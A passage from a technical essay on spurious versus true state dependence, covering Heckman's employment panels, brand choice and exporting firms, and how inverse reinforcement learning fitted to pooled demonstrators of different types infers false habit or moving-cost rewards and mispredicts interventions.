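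Giving each woman her own intercept removes this bias, but only if the records are long. In a footnote, Heckman warns that with two years per woman, the estimate of δ can never be positive, even when the true effect is positive. The same problem appears in the two-location example, where the true value is 0. With three days of data per person, separate intercepts change the coefficient from 0.64 to −0.5. Each person's intercept is estimated from the same few days, so a day at A raises that person's average and makes the other days look low by comparison. With ten pairs of successive days per person, the error is still −0.1.

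The shared intercept also distorts other estimates. Heckman's example is the effect of children, which he took to reduce women's employment. Women with more children have usually worked less in the past. Because a pooled regression overstates the effect of past work, it attributes too much of these women's low employment to their lack of experience and too little to their children.

His algebra implies that if the number of children is unrelated to φ, the error in the children coefficient equals the error in δ times the reduction in past work associated with each child. Suppose each child is associated with half a year less past work, and the pooled estimate of δ is too high by 0.1. The estimated effect of a child is then too high by 0.05, so a true effect of −0.08 would appear as −0.03.

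### Married women's employment

Heckman tested how much this matters in practice with data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that at the time interviewed the same families every year. His samples were 198 white women aged 45–59 in 1968 and 332 aged 30–44, all of whom stayed married to the same man for the seven years of data. He fitted his models to yearly observations from 1968 to 1970 and counted a woman as working in a given year if she did any paid work that year.

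About four in five of the older women and three in four of the younger women worked either in all three years or in none. His counts imply that an older woman who worked one year had a 91% chance of working the next, compared with 10% for one who did not.

In Heckman's main model, a woman works if the advantage of working over not working is positive. This advantage depends partly on factors the survey recorded, including her education, children, work experience, the family's other income and unemployment. The rest is unmeasured and follows a normal distribution, which makes this a *probit* model. Heckman allowed the unmeasured part to be correlated from year to year, so a woman with an unrecorded taste for work in 1968 would probably still have it in 1970. Setting these correlations to zero gives a model that ignores types.

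The table shows the estimated effect of each recent year of work, meaning work since the survey began.

| How the model treats unmeasured differences | Women aged 45–59 | Women aged 30–44 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Lets their correlations between years take any pattern | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Makes their correlations fade at a constant rate | 0.27 | 0.12 |

For an older woman who would otherwise have a 50% chance of working, the model that ignores types implies that one recent year of work raises that chance to 93%. With an effect of 0.14, it rises only to about 55%. Heckman concluded that ignoring these differences overstates the effect of past work tenfold. But the model he finally preferred for the older women, shown in the last row, implies an overstatement of about fivefold.

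The evidence that any true dependence remains is weak. For the older women, neither estimate, 0.14 or 0.27, is significant by the usual test. Heckman also compared how well the models fit with and without recent work, and this test found the effect significant at the 10% level in every version. It was significant at the 5% level only when he assumed that unmeasured differences had the same spread every year. He provisionally accepted that recent work matters for this group.

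For the younger women, he found no effect. He distrusted the estimate of 0.37, although it was statistically significant, because the calculation was numerically unstable. The estimate of 0.12 was no larger than its standard error. He suggested that women with young children gain less experience of lasting value from a year of work. That may be true, but the difference between 0.27 and 0.12 is well within sampling error, so these data are not good evidence that the two groups differ.

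Ignoring types also distorted the other coefficients, though not always as the theory predicts. Among older women, it shrank the effect of each child from −0.14 to −0.09, as expected, but hardly changed the separate effect of having children under six. The effect of national unemployment went from −0.10 to −1.30.

Past work can affect present work in several ways. In a wider sample of 672 women aged 25–65, Heckman estimated that 49% of the effect came from the higher wages that experience brings. The remaining 51% came from everything else, such as habit and the fixed costs of entering the labour force. This split requires that local unemployment affect women's decisions only through wages, a condition he admitted "could easily be challenged".

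### Last year's work as a stand-in for type

A researcher who only wants good forecasts might not care whether the effect of past work is spurious. If a woman's work last year reveals her type, including it in the model could be enough. This is also much easier than the alternatives. In their study of wives' work behaviour, Nakamura and Nakamura (1985) called estimating some of them "a forbidding task even when good quality panel data are available".

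Heckman tested this shortcut by forecasting the older women's work in 1971–73, years he had not used to fit the models. The table groups his forecasts by whether a woman never worked, always worked or changed status at least once. The last column is a chi-square measure of misfit across all eight possible work patterns, and lower values mean a better fit.

| Model | Never worked | Always worked | Changed status | Misfit |
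|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual numbers | 96 | 76 | 26 | – |
| Fading differences, effect of recent work | 94 | 62 | 42 | 49 |
| Fixed differences, no effect of recent work | 140 | 35 | 23 | 66 |
| No differences, effect of recent work | 145 | 2 | 51 | 4,419 |
| No differences, no effect of recent work | 36 | 37 | 125 | 222 |

The shortcut, a model with recent work as the only source of persistence, predicted that two women would work in all three years, but 76 did. Its predictions were far worse than those of the model with no source of persistence, probably in part because of its huge coefficient on national unemployment. Unemployment was higher in 1971–73 than in the years used to fit the model, so the model predicted that many women would stop working when they in fact continued.

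Heckman's own model fits best, although still poorly. It did better overall than the model with fixed differences, which he had developed with Willis in 1977, because it was closer on the women who never changed status. It was worse at predicting changes of status, which Heckman wrote was its main advantage over the older model. There were 26 changes, and the older model predicted 23 while the new one predicted 42.

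### Differences that fade

The two best models in the table differ in what they treat as a type. In the 1977 model, each woman's unmeasured taste for work has a permanent part and a part drawn afresh every year, so her tastes in 1968 and 1970 should be as closely correlated as her tastes in 1968 and 1969. Heckman instead estimated correlations of about 0.92 between neighbouring years and 0.85 between years two apart. Since 0.92 × 0.92 is about 0.85, the correlation seems to fade at a constant rate, as in his fourth urn scheme, where a random portion of the balls changes after every draw. At that rate, it would fall to around 0.4 after ten years.

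Three years of data are weak evidence for this, but larger samples support it. In *Classification Error in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Keane and Sauer (2009) used data Hyslop assembled from the same survey on 1,812 married women from 1979 to 1985. Among women who had worked in just one of the previous two years, 72% of those who had worked in the more recent year worked again, compared with 40% of those who had worked in the earlier year. If each woman had a fixed type and, given that type, chose independently each year, the order would make no difference. So either working in one year itself affects later choices, or women's unmeasured circumstances change over time and recent work is better evidence of their current circumstances.

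Confusing these two explanations can produce spurious state dependence even in a model that allows for fixed types. Suppose that each night, each person in the two-location example has a one in ten chance of switching their preferred location, regardless of where they spent the day. Over a long period, everyone is at A half the time, so their individual intercepts are all the same and correct for nothing. But the chance of A is 0.756 after a day at A and 0.244 after a day at B. An analyst who controls for fixed types would find an effect of 0.51, although yesterday's location has no effect on anyone.

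Leaving out true dependence causes the reverse mistake. If work does make later work more likely, a model without that effect attributes the persistence to larger or longer-lasting differences between women. Heckman thought this was why the 1977 model attributed about 94% of the unexplained variation to fixed differences. But he did not report a model that combined fixed differences with an effect of recent work, so his results don't directly test whether a model with that effect still needs differences that fade over time.

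His method also assumes that women's unmeasured characteristics affect their choices but that past choices don't affect those characteristics, which he could not test. Suppose women learn skills at work that the survey does not record, and some learn more than others. Those skills make them more likely to work later, which is true state dependence, but the model would count part of this effect as a difference between women. The estimates of 0.14 and 0.27 could therefore be too low.

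### Mistakes in the record

Estimates of persistence are also sensitive to small errors in the data. If a woman works every year but the survey wrongly records one year as not working, she appears to leave work and return. False changes like this make lasting differences between women look smaller than they are.

Keane and Sauer found that a few errors in women's recorded work status were enough to change the conclusions of a leading study by Hyslop. His model allowed for fixed differences between women, unmeasured circumstances that fade over time, and a true effect of last year's work on this year's. Keane and Sauer reproduced his estimates almost exactly, then extended the model to allow for recording errors.

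| | Hyslop's estimates | With recording errors |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of working last year | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| Share of unexplained variation due to fixed differences | 0.49 | 0.78–0.79 |
| Year-to-year correlation of temporary circumstances | −0.21 | 0.62–0.65 |

Across their models, Keane and Sauer estimated that the survey misrecorded only 1.3% to 1.8% of observations. These rates are broadly similar to those Poterba and Summers found in another American survey, which re-interviewed households to check their answers. Correcting for these errors also gives a more believable picture of temporary circumstances. A negative correlation between one year's circumstances and the next's would mean that an unusually favourable year for work tends to come just before an unusually unfavourable one.

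It also changed the results on children. Hyslop could not reject the hypothesis that the number of children a woman has is unrelated to her fixed taste for work, but Keane and Sauer rejected it overwhelmingly. In their final model, the estimated effect of a child under three strengthened from −0.25 to −0.42 as the estimated effect of past work fell. Heckman predicted this pattern, although the simple version of his argument treats children as unrelated to a woman's fixed taste for work, which these results contradict.

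An effect of 0.73 is still substantial. It would raise a 50% chance of working to 77%, and it is many times its standard error. In the raw data, 91% of women who worked in one year also worked in the next, compared with 22% of those who had not. A probit model fitted to those two figures alone would give an effect of 2.1. By this rough measure, about a third of the apparent dependence is true state dependence, and the rest comes from differences between women, recorded or not.

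### Brand choice

Shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time. Whether this is habit or taste matters to a firm considering a price cut. A temporary discount also raises later sales if buying a brand makes people more likely to buy it again, but not if loyal customers simply like the brand. Keane reported in 1997 that measured dependence on past purchases shrinks, but does not disappear, when models describe differences in taste better.

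Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, allowed households' tastes to follow a flexible range of distributions, so that an unusual mix of tastes would not be mistaken for habit. They still found that past purchases affected present ones, and they concluded that tastes drifting over time do not explain the result. They considered several possible explanations, including that buying a brand makes people like it more and that people stick with a familiar brand because looking for another takes effort.

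The evidence that some true dependence exists in brand choice is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2020), a later study by the same researchers with Simonov, found that mishandling the start of the purchase record can by itself bias the estimate by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

### Exporting firms

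Firms show even more persistence than people. Kaiser and Kongsted (2004), in *True Versus Spurious State Dependence in Firm Performance*, used surveys to follow 459 West German manufacturers from 1992 to 2000. Of the firms that exported in one year, 98% did so again in the next, while only 13% of non-exporters started. This could be true state dependence, since a firm that has paid to enter a foreign market does not have to pay again to stay there. It could also arise because some firms have better managers or products that sell well abroad.

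Kaiser and Kongsted used a logit model, in which coefficients measure changes in log odds. The raw percentages imply an effect of about 5.7 for having exported the year before. They estimated the true effect in three ways:

| Assumption about firms' types | Effect of exporting last year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to a firm's size and other recorded characteristics | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| May depend on those characteristics and on whether the firm exported at the start | 2.8 | 0.4 |
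| None | 2.5 | 1.7 |

All three estimates are positive but less than half the raw figure. Kaiser and Kongsted concluded that true state dependence is robust and that lasting differences matter less than earlier studies had suggested. They preferred the middle estimate because it is close to the one made without assumptions about types.

The last estimate is too imprecise to give much support. It rests on only 114 usable sequences of exporting and not exporting, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 5.8, which includes zero and both of the other estimates. In a larger sample of 717 firms, the same method gave 3.05 with a standard error of 1.65, which is significant only at the 10% level. The choice between 1.8 and 2.8 also greatly affects how important types seem, since lasting differences account for over 90% of the unexplained variation in the first model and about 40%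 in the second.

All three methods also assume that temporary influences on a firm are independent from year to year. If foreign demand for a firm's products rose and fell slowly, runs of exporting years would appear even without true dependence. Roberts and Tybout, whose study of Colombian firms was the model for this one, tested for such slow changes and found no significant evidence of them. Kaiser and Kongsted did not repeat the test on the German data.

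True dependence does not guarantee a lasting effect, though they concluded that if a government turns non-exporters into exporters, "the effect is likely to be lasting". Take a firm with an 80% chance of exporting if it exported last year and a 20% chance if it did not, which corresponds to an effect of 2.8. A one-off push into exporting raises its chance of exporting by 60 percentage points after one year, but by only 36 after two and 8 after five. *Heterogeneity and Dynamic Dependence in Panel Analysis of Individual Behavior* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about employment, using Australian data on people who suffered a health shock. In its model, past employment affects present employment, but a temporary shock has only a temporary effect.

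## How one reward fitted to everyone absorbs the sorting

A regression of today's choice on yesterday's only describes a pattern, whereas dynamic discrete choice and IRL are meant to explain it by finding a reward that would lead someone to behave that way. If the records mix several types of people, the method fits a single reward to all of them, and that reward must also account for differences in behaviour between states that arise only because different types of people are in those states.

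### The policy in pooled data

Suppose type k makes up a share wₖ of the demonstrators and follows the policy πₖ(a | s). Its *occupancy* dₖ(s) is how often it visits state s. Of all the recorded visits to s, the share that comes from type k is

P(k | s) = wₖ dₖ(s) / Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼ(s)

so the frequency of action a in that state, across everyone, is

π̄(a | s) = Σₖ P(k | s) πₖ(a | s)

This is the *pooled policy*. With enough data, any sufficiently flexible method that estimates one policy for all demonstrators will arrive at it.

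The state enters the formula in two places. πₖ(a | s) is how type k behaves in state s, and P(k | s) is the probability that someone in that state is of type k. Pooled behaviour can therefore change from state to state even if no type's behaviour does. In the two-location example, the state is yesterday's location, and neither type's choice depends on it. But nine in ten of the people who were at A yesterday prefer A, so the pooled chance of choosing A is 0.82 after a day at A, compared with 0.18 after a day at B.

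Pooling creates no false dependence on the state unless the types are sorted across states. If the types are present in the same proportions in every state, P(k | s) is just wₖ, and π̄ varies with the state only if some type's policy does. For example, if a coin toss decided where each person woke up, and the analyst recorded that place as the state, both types would be equally common in both places. The pooled chance of going to A would then be 0.5 from either place, though this would still describe any individual poorly.

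### A moving cost that nobody has

To see what reward an analyst would infer from the two-location data, let s be yesterday's location and a today's. Today's location is tomorrow's state, so the next state is simply a. Suppose the analyst allows for a taste for A, written θ, and a cost of moving, written c:

r(s, a) = θ·[a = A] − c·[a ≠ s]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. With the shock scale σ set to 1, the soft Bellman equation gives

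Q(s, a) = θ·[a = A] − c·[a ≠ s] + βV(a)

Under the softmax rule, the log odds of choosing A are Q(s, A) − Q(s, B). Setting these equal to the log odds in the pooled data gives one equation for each state:

after a day at A: θ + c + β(V(A) − V(B)) = ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52

after a day at B: θ − c + β(V(A) − V(B)) = ln(0.18/0.82) = −1.52

Subtracting one line from the other gives 2c = 3.03, so the moving cost is 1.52. Adding them gives θ + β(V(A) − V(B)) = 0. This does not yet show that θ is zero, because worse prospects after a day at A could offset a taste for it. The values settle the matter:

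V(A) = ln(exp(θ + βV(A)) + exp(−c + βV(B)))

V(B) = ln(exp(θ − c + βV(A)) + exp(βV(B)))

Because θ + βV(A) = βV(B), both right-hand sides equal βV(B) + ln(1 + exp(−c)). So V(A) = V(B), and θ must be zero. This holds for any discount factor, so the analyst gets the same answer however far ahead people look.

Fitting each type separately gives the true rewards. Each type's log odds are the same in both states, so c is zero, and the tastes are the 2.20 and −2.20 found earlier.

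The pooled reward therefore describes a person who doesn't care which location they are at but dislikes moving between them. In fact, half the group likes A, half likes B, and none of them minds moving. The pooled reward still correctly implies that people move on 18% of days. Each person in the data moves that often because they sometimes visit the place they like less and usually go back the next day.

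The false moving cost depends on the strength of the tastes. If half the group has a taste of +τ and half −τ, the pooled cost is ln cosh τ, where cosh τ is the average of exp(τ) and exp(−τ). For weak tastes, this is about τ²/2. People who choose their preferred location with probability 0.6 have tastes of ±0.41, and pooling them gives a moving cost of only 0.08. For strong tastes, the pooled cost is close to τ − 0.69, so most of the taste turns into a moving cost.

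Recording more of the past makes the false reward look like a habit. Suppose the state includes the last four days and β = 0. The pooled reward advantage of A is 0 for someone who spent two of the four days there, 2.09 for three days and 2.20 for all four. An analyst could easily mistake this for a taste for A that people acquire by going there.

### A reward for staying that seems to grow

The same thing happens with time spent in a state. Suppose the fast and slow leavers, whose monthly chances of leaving are always 0.5 and 0.1, don't look ahead (β = 0). If the analyst sets the reward for leaving to zero, the reward for staying is the log odds of staying, ln((1 − h)/h), where h is the exit rate.

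| Month | Reward for staying, pooled | Fast leavers | Slow leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 0 | 2.20 |

The pooled reward nearly doubles in three months and keeps climbing towards 2.20 as the fast leavers drop out. It looks as if people grow attached to the state, although each person's reward for staying is constant.

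Here the discount factor does affect the answer. Suppose that leaving is final and has a total value of zero. The softmax rule makes the exit rate in month t equal to 1/(1 + exp(Q)), where Q is the value of staying, so V in that month is −ln h(t). The reward for staying is then

ln((1 − h(t))/h(t)) + β ln h(t + 1)

With β = 0.9, this gives pooled rewards of −0.43, −0.34, −0.24 and −0.13 for the four months. The true rewards are −0.62 for fast leavers and 0.12 for slow ones. The pooled reward should be flat, but it still rises, now by about 0.3 instead of 0.8 because part of the appeal of staying is the option to leave later.

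### Why a good fit gives no warning

Even a model of a person who does not exist can fit perfectly by the standards that IRL methods usually apply.

The reason is a property of occupancies, which Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use to describe what demonstrators can do in a given environment. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s) be the probability of starting in s. Every occupancy satisfies

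Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − β) μ(s′) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

where the last sum runs over all states s and actions a. The left side is the total time spent in s′. The right side counts the two ways of getting there, which are starting there and arriving from a previous state. The converse also holds. Any set of non-negative numbers that satisfies the equation is the occupancy of some policy, and dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s gives that policy.

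The equation is linear, so if two occupancies satisfy it, any weighted average of them does too. The average occupancy of a mixed group is therefore the occupancy of a single policy that depends only on the current state. The division shows that this policy is the pooled policy π̄, with visits weighted by the discount factor. If the types start from different distributions, as in the two-location example, the same argument works with μ as the average of those distributions.

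Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for a policy whose feature totals match those of the demonstrators, and such a policy now always exists. Suppose the features in the two-location example are days spent at A and days on which the person moved. In the pooled data, the demonstrators spend half of all days at A and move on 18% of days. The reward with a penalty of 1.52 for moving reproduces both figures exactly.

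Adversarial methods don't reveal the problem either. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, one network learns a policy while another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's state–action pairs from the demonstrators'. Rawat and Rust explain that at equilibrium the objective measures the distance between the learner's and the demonstrators' occupancies. A learner that follows π̄ reduces this distance to zero, so the discriminator can do no better than guess.

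Adversarial IRL (AIRL), a related method, tries to recover a reward as well as a policy. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the score AIRL learns for each action is the logarithm of the demonstrators' policy. With pooled data, this score is log π̄(a | s). Better optimisation or more data only brings the result closer to the pooled policy.

Comparing models by likelihood can make this problem worse. A standard measure of error is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the choice a person made. In the two-location example, a model with no moving cost and no taste has an error of 0.69 per day. Adding a moving cost lowers the error to 0.47, while a model given everyone's type would reach 0.33. The false moving cost therefore provides 60% of the possible improvement, and a statistical test on a reasonably large sample would favour including it.

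The data contain evidence of the types. Under the pooled policy, a person who was at A yesterday has the same chance of being there today whatever they did before, but in the data that chance also depends on the earlier days. An occupancy loses this evidence because it only records how often people take each action in each state, not which visits belong to the same person.

### How normalisation moves the error around

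The calculations above gave a single answer only because they restricted the reward. In general, many rewards lead to the same policy. Take any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

The value of every action in state s then rises by the same amount, Φ(s), so the choice probabilities stay the same. Kang proves this and credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing that there is no other ambiguity when the discount factor and transition probabilities are known.

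One simple member of this family is the logarithm of the demonstrators' policy, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses as a reward. V is then zero everywhere because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the softmax rule returns the policy. In the two-location example, this reward is −0.20 for staying and −1.71 for moving, which gives the same false moving cost of 1.52.

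They prove that this reward gives the right differences in value between policies, even though the true reward remains unknown. The proof assumes that one reward produced all the behaviour. With several types of demonstrator, the values would be those of the imaginary person who follows π̄.

Economists often choose one reward from the family by assuming they know the payoff of one action, the *anchor action*, in every state. In Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor action was replacing the engine. Kang describes the assumption as a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor leads to wrong rewards even if the model fits perfectly. The two views are compatible because the choice of anchor changes what the estimated reward means without changing the fit.

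Switching costs raise a similar problem. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) points out that analysts need to normalise them even if consumers do not differ in lasting ways, do not look ahead, and reveal the exact differences in utility between products. The two-location example shows why, since the data provide only two log odds for three unknowns: the taste for A, the cost of moving from A to B, and the cost of moving from B to A. Assuming that both moves cost the same is one possible normalisation, and the table shows two others that fit the pooled data equally well.

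| What the analyst assumes | Taste for A if β = 0 | Taste for A if β = 0.9 | Cost of moving from A to B | Cost of moving from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both moves cost the same | 0 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Moving from A to B is free | 1.52 | 0.15 | 0 | 3.03 |
| Moving from B to A is free | −1.52 | −0.15 | 3.03 | 0 |

Depending on the assumption, people in general seem to like A, like B or be indifferent. Nobody in the group has moving costs, so every assumption in the table is true of every person, and choosing a correct normalisation does not prevent the error. If the analyst fitted each type separately, all three assumptions would give the right answer, a taste of 2.20 or −2.20 and no moving costs.

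The two moving costs add up to 3.03 in every row, and would do so under any other normalisation. Φ adds the same amount to the sum of the two rewards for moving as to the sum of the two rewards for staying, so the difference between the sums never changes. For each type on its own, that difference is zero. Normalisation can therefore change where the false state dependence appears but cannot remove it.

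The same goes for the fast and slow leavers. With β = 0, the data show only how much better staying is than leaving in each month. An analyst who assumed staying is always worth the same would find that leaving becomes less and less rewarding, and might look for obstacles to leaving.

### Rewards with no term for past choices

An analyst can avoid the false moving cost by leaving moving costs out of the model, but people's preferences then look weaker than they are. If the reward depends only on today's location, the best fit to the pooled data is a taste of zero, and everyone appears to choose at random. The shocks now include the lasting differences between people. If three-quarters of the group preferred A, the pooled chance of A would be 0.7 and the estimated taste would be 0.85, below the true average of 1.10.

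*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in medicine. Suppose that treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for everyone else. Doctors always choose correctly, but the records omit blood pressure. Someone applying ordinary IRL to these records might conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors chose badly for a quarter of patients.

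A strict enough model can at least show that something is wrong. Kang explains that AIRL recovers the true reward only under several conditions, one of which is that the reward depends on the state alone. In that version, the score for going from s to s′ is

g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s)

where g is the reward and h is a correction that the method learns alongside it. To reproduce the pooled policy in the two-location example, β(h(A) − h(B)) would have to be 1.52 for people who were at A yesterday and −1.52 for people who were at B. No h can do both, so the model fits badly. The obvious remedy is to let the reward depend on the action as well, and then a moving cost makes the fit perfect.

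Leaving past choices out of the state variables isn't enough, because many ordinary variables, such as a worker's savings or the road a driver is on, are partly the result of earlier choices and so also carry information about type. Suppose half of all drivers take the motorway nine times in ten when they can, and the other half one time in ten. Among drivers already on a motorway, 82% will choose it again next time. A reward that depends on the current road can absorb this as a benefit of staying on the motorway, even though the model doesn't include past choices.

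### Evidence from IRL

No published IRL experiment appears to take demonstrators of several known types, fit one reward to all of them, and measure how much of that reward falsely depends on past choices. The claim that this false dependence arises rests on the derivations above and on evidence from econometrics.

When the discount factor β is 0, Q equals r, so fitting a logit or probit model to this year's choice already infers a reward from behaviour. The econometric evidence therefore applies directly. Heckman's estimate of the effect of recent work on older women's employment was five to ten times larger when he ignored unmeasured differences between them. In his data, a single fitted reward absorbed differences between people. This is weaker evidence about models in which people look ahead, where the size of the error can depend on β.

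*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a closely related problem in learning from demonstrations, where the expert can see something that the learner cannot and that stays fixed for a whole episode. In the simplest test, one of five levers is correct, and the expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner sees only the expert's pulls and some unreliable feedback on whether each pull was right.

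A learner trained on these records learns the pooled policy, where the state is the entire history and the type is the correct lever. In the expert's records, a pull of lever A is good evidence that A is correct. But when the learner acts alone, its formula gives its own random first pull the same weight as an expert's.

In a version with two levers, the expert is right nine times in ten and the feedback is right four times in five. If the learner pulls A at random and the feedback is negative, the chance that A is correct is 20%. The formula gives 69%, because it counts the pull as 9-to-1 evidence for A and the feedback as only 4-to-1 evidence against it. In the five-lever test, Swamy and colleagues found that for some settings this kind of learner picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, so it was right only one time in five even after 2,000 steps. A learner that ignored its own pulls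 as evidence matched the expert whenever the feedback was at all informative.

This is spurious state dependence in a learned policy. It is not quite the missing experiment, because the learner copies actions instead of inferring a reward, and the episodes differ in task rather than in the expert's preferences.

Benac and colleagues infer rewards and represent everything missing from a record by a factor that stays fixed for the whole trajectory, much like a type. They ask how large these factors must be for the recorded decisions to look optimal, and test the method on simulated navigation, simulated cancer treatment and intensive-care records. The method measures how much information could be missing, but not whether the fitted reward overstates the effect of past choices.

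Their method could also understate the role of types if the recorded state includes past behaviour. It first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded data, then holds that reward fixed and uses the hidden factors to explain whatever is left. In the two-location example, the first step would attribute much of the persistence to a moving cost. This order makes sense for finding the least information that could be missing, but it attributes to state dependence behaviour that types could also explain.

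Kim and colleagues study several demonstrators who share one reward but differ in skill. They prove that a maximum entropy estimate can stay wrong by a fixed amount no matter how close some blend of the demonstrators comes to optimal behaviour, even if the analyst allows each demonstrator a different level of randomness. They note that maximum likelihood tends to give a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often. Their own method keeps every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount. But it assumes one true reward, so it is not designed for people who want different things.

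More general work gives reason to expect problems but doesn't settle this case. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments from 2021 in which a wrong model of how demonstrators behave led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a less wrong model led to smaller ones. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if a reward that relies on it fails when the starting states or the dynamics change. Its causal diagram includes an unobserved variable that may differ between the settings in which people gave demonstrations. A demonstrator's type could be that variable, but the setting is a known label in the diagram, while types are unlabeled.

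### What current applications do

Some applications include hidden types from the start. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) gives each person a lasting, unrecorded type and includes two kinds of state dependence in the reward, one on the last choice and one on the time since the person last changed. Without the types, the false moving cost would appear in the first and the growing reward for staying in the second.

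Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues that used AIRL on readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. As in the earlier stopping problem, readers who reach a late episode probably liked the series more to begin with, so a pooled reward could make late episodes look better than they are. Lee and colleagues allowed for unobserved differences between readers. They also assumed that giving up has a payoff of zero, which fixes the normalisation but, as with the moving costs, would not have accounted for those differences by itself.

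In the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips pooled across drivers. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A function that large could represent almost any pattern in where drivers go, including patterns due to sorting. We can't tell from this improvement whether it did, because a pooled reward can predict the routes people usually take while being wrong about why they take them.

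Cofler, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool households and include past behaviour in the state. They used smart-meter data to study how Italian households' use of electricity for cooling changed between the summers of 2021 and 2023, as energy prices soared and then eased. They sorted households into 11 clusters of 3,098 to 24,088 users by consumption, exposure to heat, income, local surroundings and other recorded characteristics, then fitted a separate AIRL reward to each of four clusters. An action is a change in consumption from one four-hour period to the next, and the state includes four past values of consumption.

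Clustering removes many of the differences between households, but the method still assumes that each cluster "represents a single behaviour". Suppose one household in a cluster typically uses 0.2 kW and another 0.6 kW, and each varies at random around its own level. Recent consumption would then indicate which household the data came from, so a single reward fitted to both could favour staying close to recent consumption and make both households appear to act out of habit.

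It is not known whether this affects the Italian results. The main findings concern how consumption responds to heat, not to past consumption, and Cofler and colleagues say that many other rewards could also explain the data and that theirs do not directly measure what households want. But their results suggest that a cluster can contain more than one kind of behaviour. When they divided the high-consumption cluster further, they found two groups with nearly the same income, surroundings and average consumption. One used more electricity in the afternoon and the other in the evening. In 2022, the afternoon group cut its consumption sharply in very hot conditions, while the evening group's response to such heat hardly changed.

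## Wrong predictions and wrong actions from the pooled estimate

A pooled estimate can accurately predict what people will do if left alone but be badly wrong about what they will do after someone intervenes, because a past choice reveals a person's type only if that person was free to make it.

### Forecasts when nobody intervenes

In the two-location example, the pooled model correctly predicts that 82% of the people at A today will be there tomorrow. A café at A can use this prediction to estimate how many of today's customers will return, without knowing why.

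The pooled model's longer-range forecasts are wrong even if nobody intervenes. The model uses only the latest location, so it predicts that 70% of the people at A today will be there the day after tomorrow. The true share is still 82%, because each person's type stays the same. The model also predicts that 8% of people will spend the next ten days at A without a break, but the true share is 17%. Heckman noted that employment models that ignore types overstate turnover in the same way.

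### Moving everyone to B

Suppose everyone has to spend one day at B. The pooled model predicts that 18% will choose A the next day, because that is the share who do so after a day at B in the data. In fact 50% will, because the forced day changes nobody's tastes. The model also predicts a slow recovery, to 30% on the second day and 37% on the third. In total, it predicts that the forced day reduces later visits to A by almost 0.9 per person, when the true reduction is zero.

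The model predicts that 18% of the group will go to A the next day, which is correct for the half who would have been at B anyway. The error comes from the other half, whom the move kept away from A. Nine in ten of them prefer A, so 82% of that half go there the next day.

Observing someone at B is evidence about their type, and imposing B on them is not. Of the people who choose B on a given day, 90% prefer it. If someone sends the whole group there, only 50% of the people at B prefer it. In the notation of the previous section, the chance of action *a* in state *s* is

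for people observed in s: Σₖ P(k | s) πₖ(a | s)

for people moved to s: Σₖ wₖ πₖ(a | s)

If being in *s* really changes people, that effect is part of πₖ and appears in both lines. The lines differ only in their weights. The first uses the mix of types among people who put themselves in *s*, and the second uses the mix in the whole group.

The pooled estimate is harmless when the two lines agree, which happens if every state contains the same mix of types or if all types behave alike in the state concerned. The lines nearly agree if types differ little. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the pooled model predicts that 48% will choose A after the forced day, close to the true 50%.

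### Would a year of work reduce later unemployment?

Phelps argued that an intervention of this kind, keeping people in work now, makes them less likely to be unemployed later. Cripps and Tarling disputed this.

Suppose that a tenth of workers have a 50% chance of being unemployed in any year, the rest have a 5% chance, and being unemployed one year doesn't change either group's chance of being unemployed later. In the pooled data, 28.7% of the people unemployed this year are unemployed next year, compared with 7.5% of those employed this year. Now suppose a government finds a year's work for 1,000 people who would otherwise have been unemployed.

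This invented economy fits the assumptions of Cripps and Tarling, so the scheme gives 1,000 people a year's work and has no later effect. The following year, 287 of them are unemployed, as they would have been without it. An economist who shared Phelps's view, and took the gap between these percentages as the effect of experience, would expect only 75 to be unemployed that year. Smaller gains in later years would bring the expected total to about 270 person-years of unemployment avoided. That forecast would have been right if the same two percentages had come from true state dependence alone.

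Heckman's estimates for older married women fall between these extremes. Past employment still seemed to matter after he allowed for types, but far less than in his model without types.

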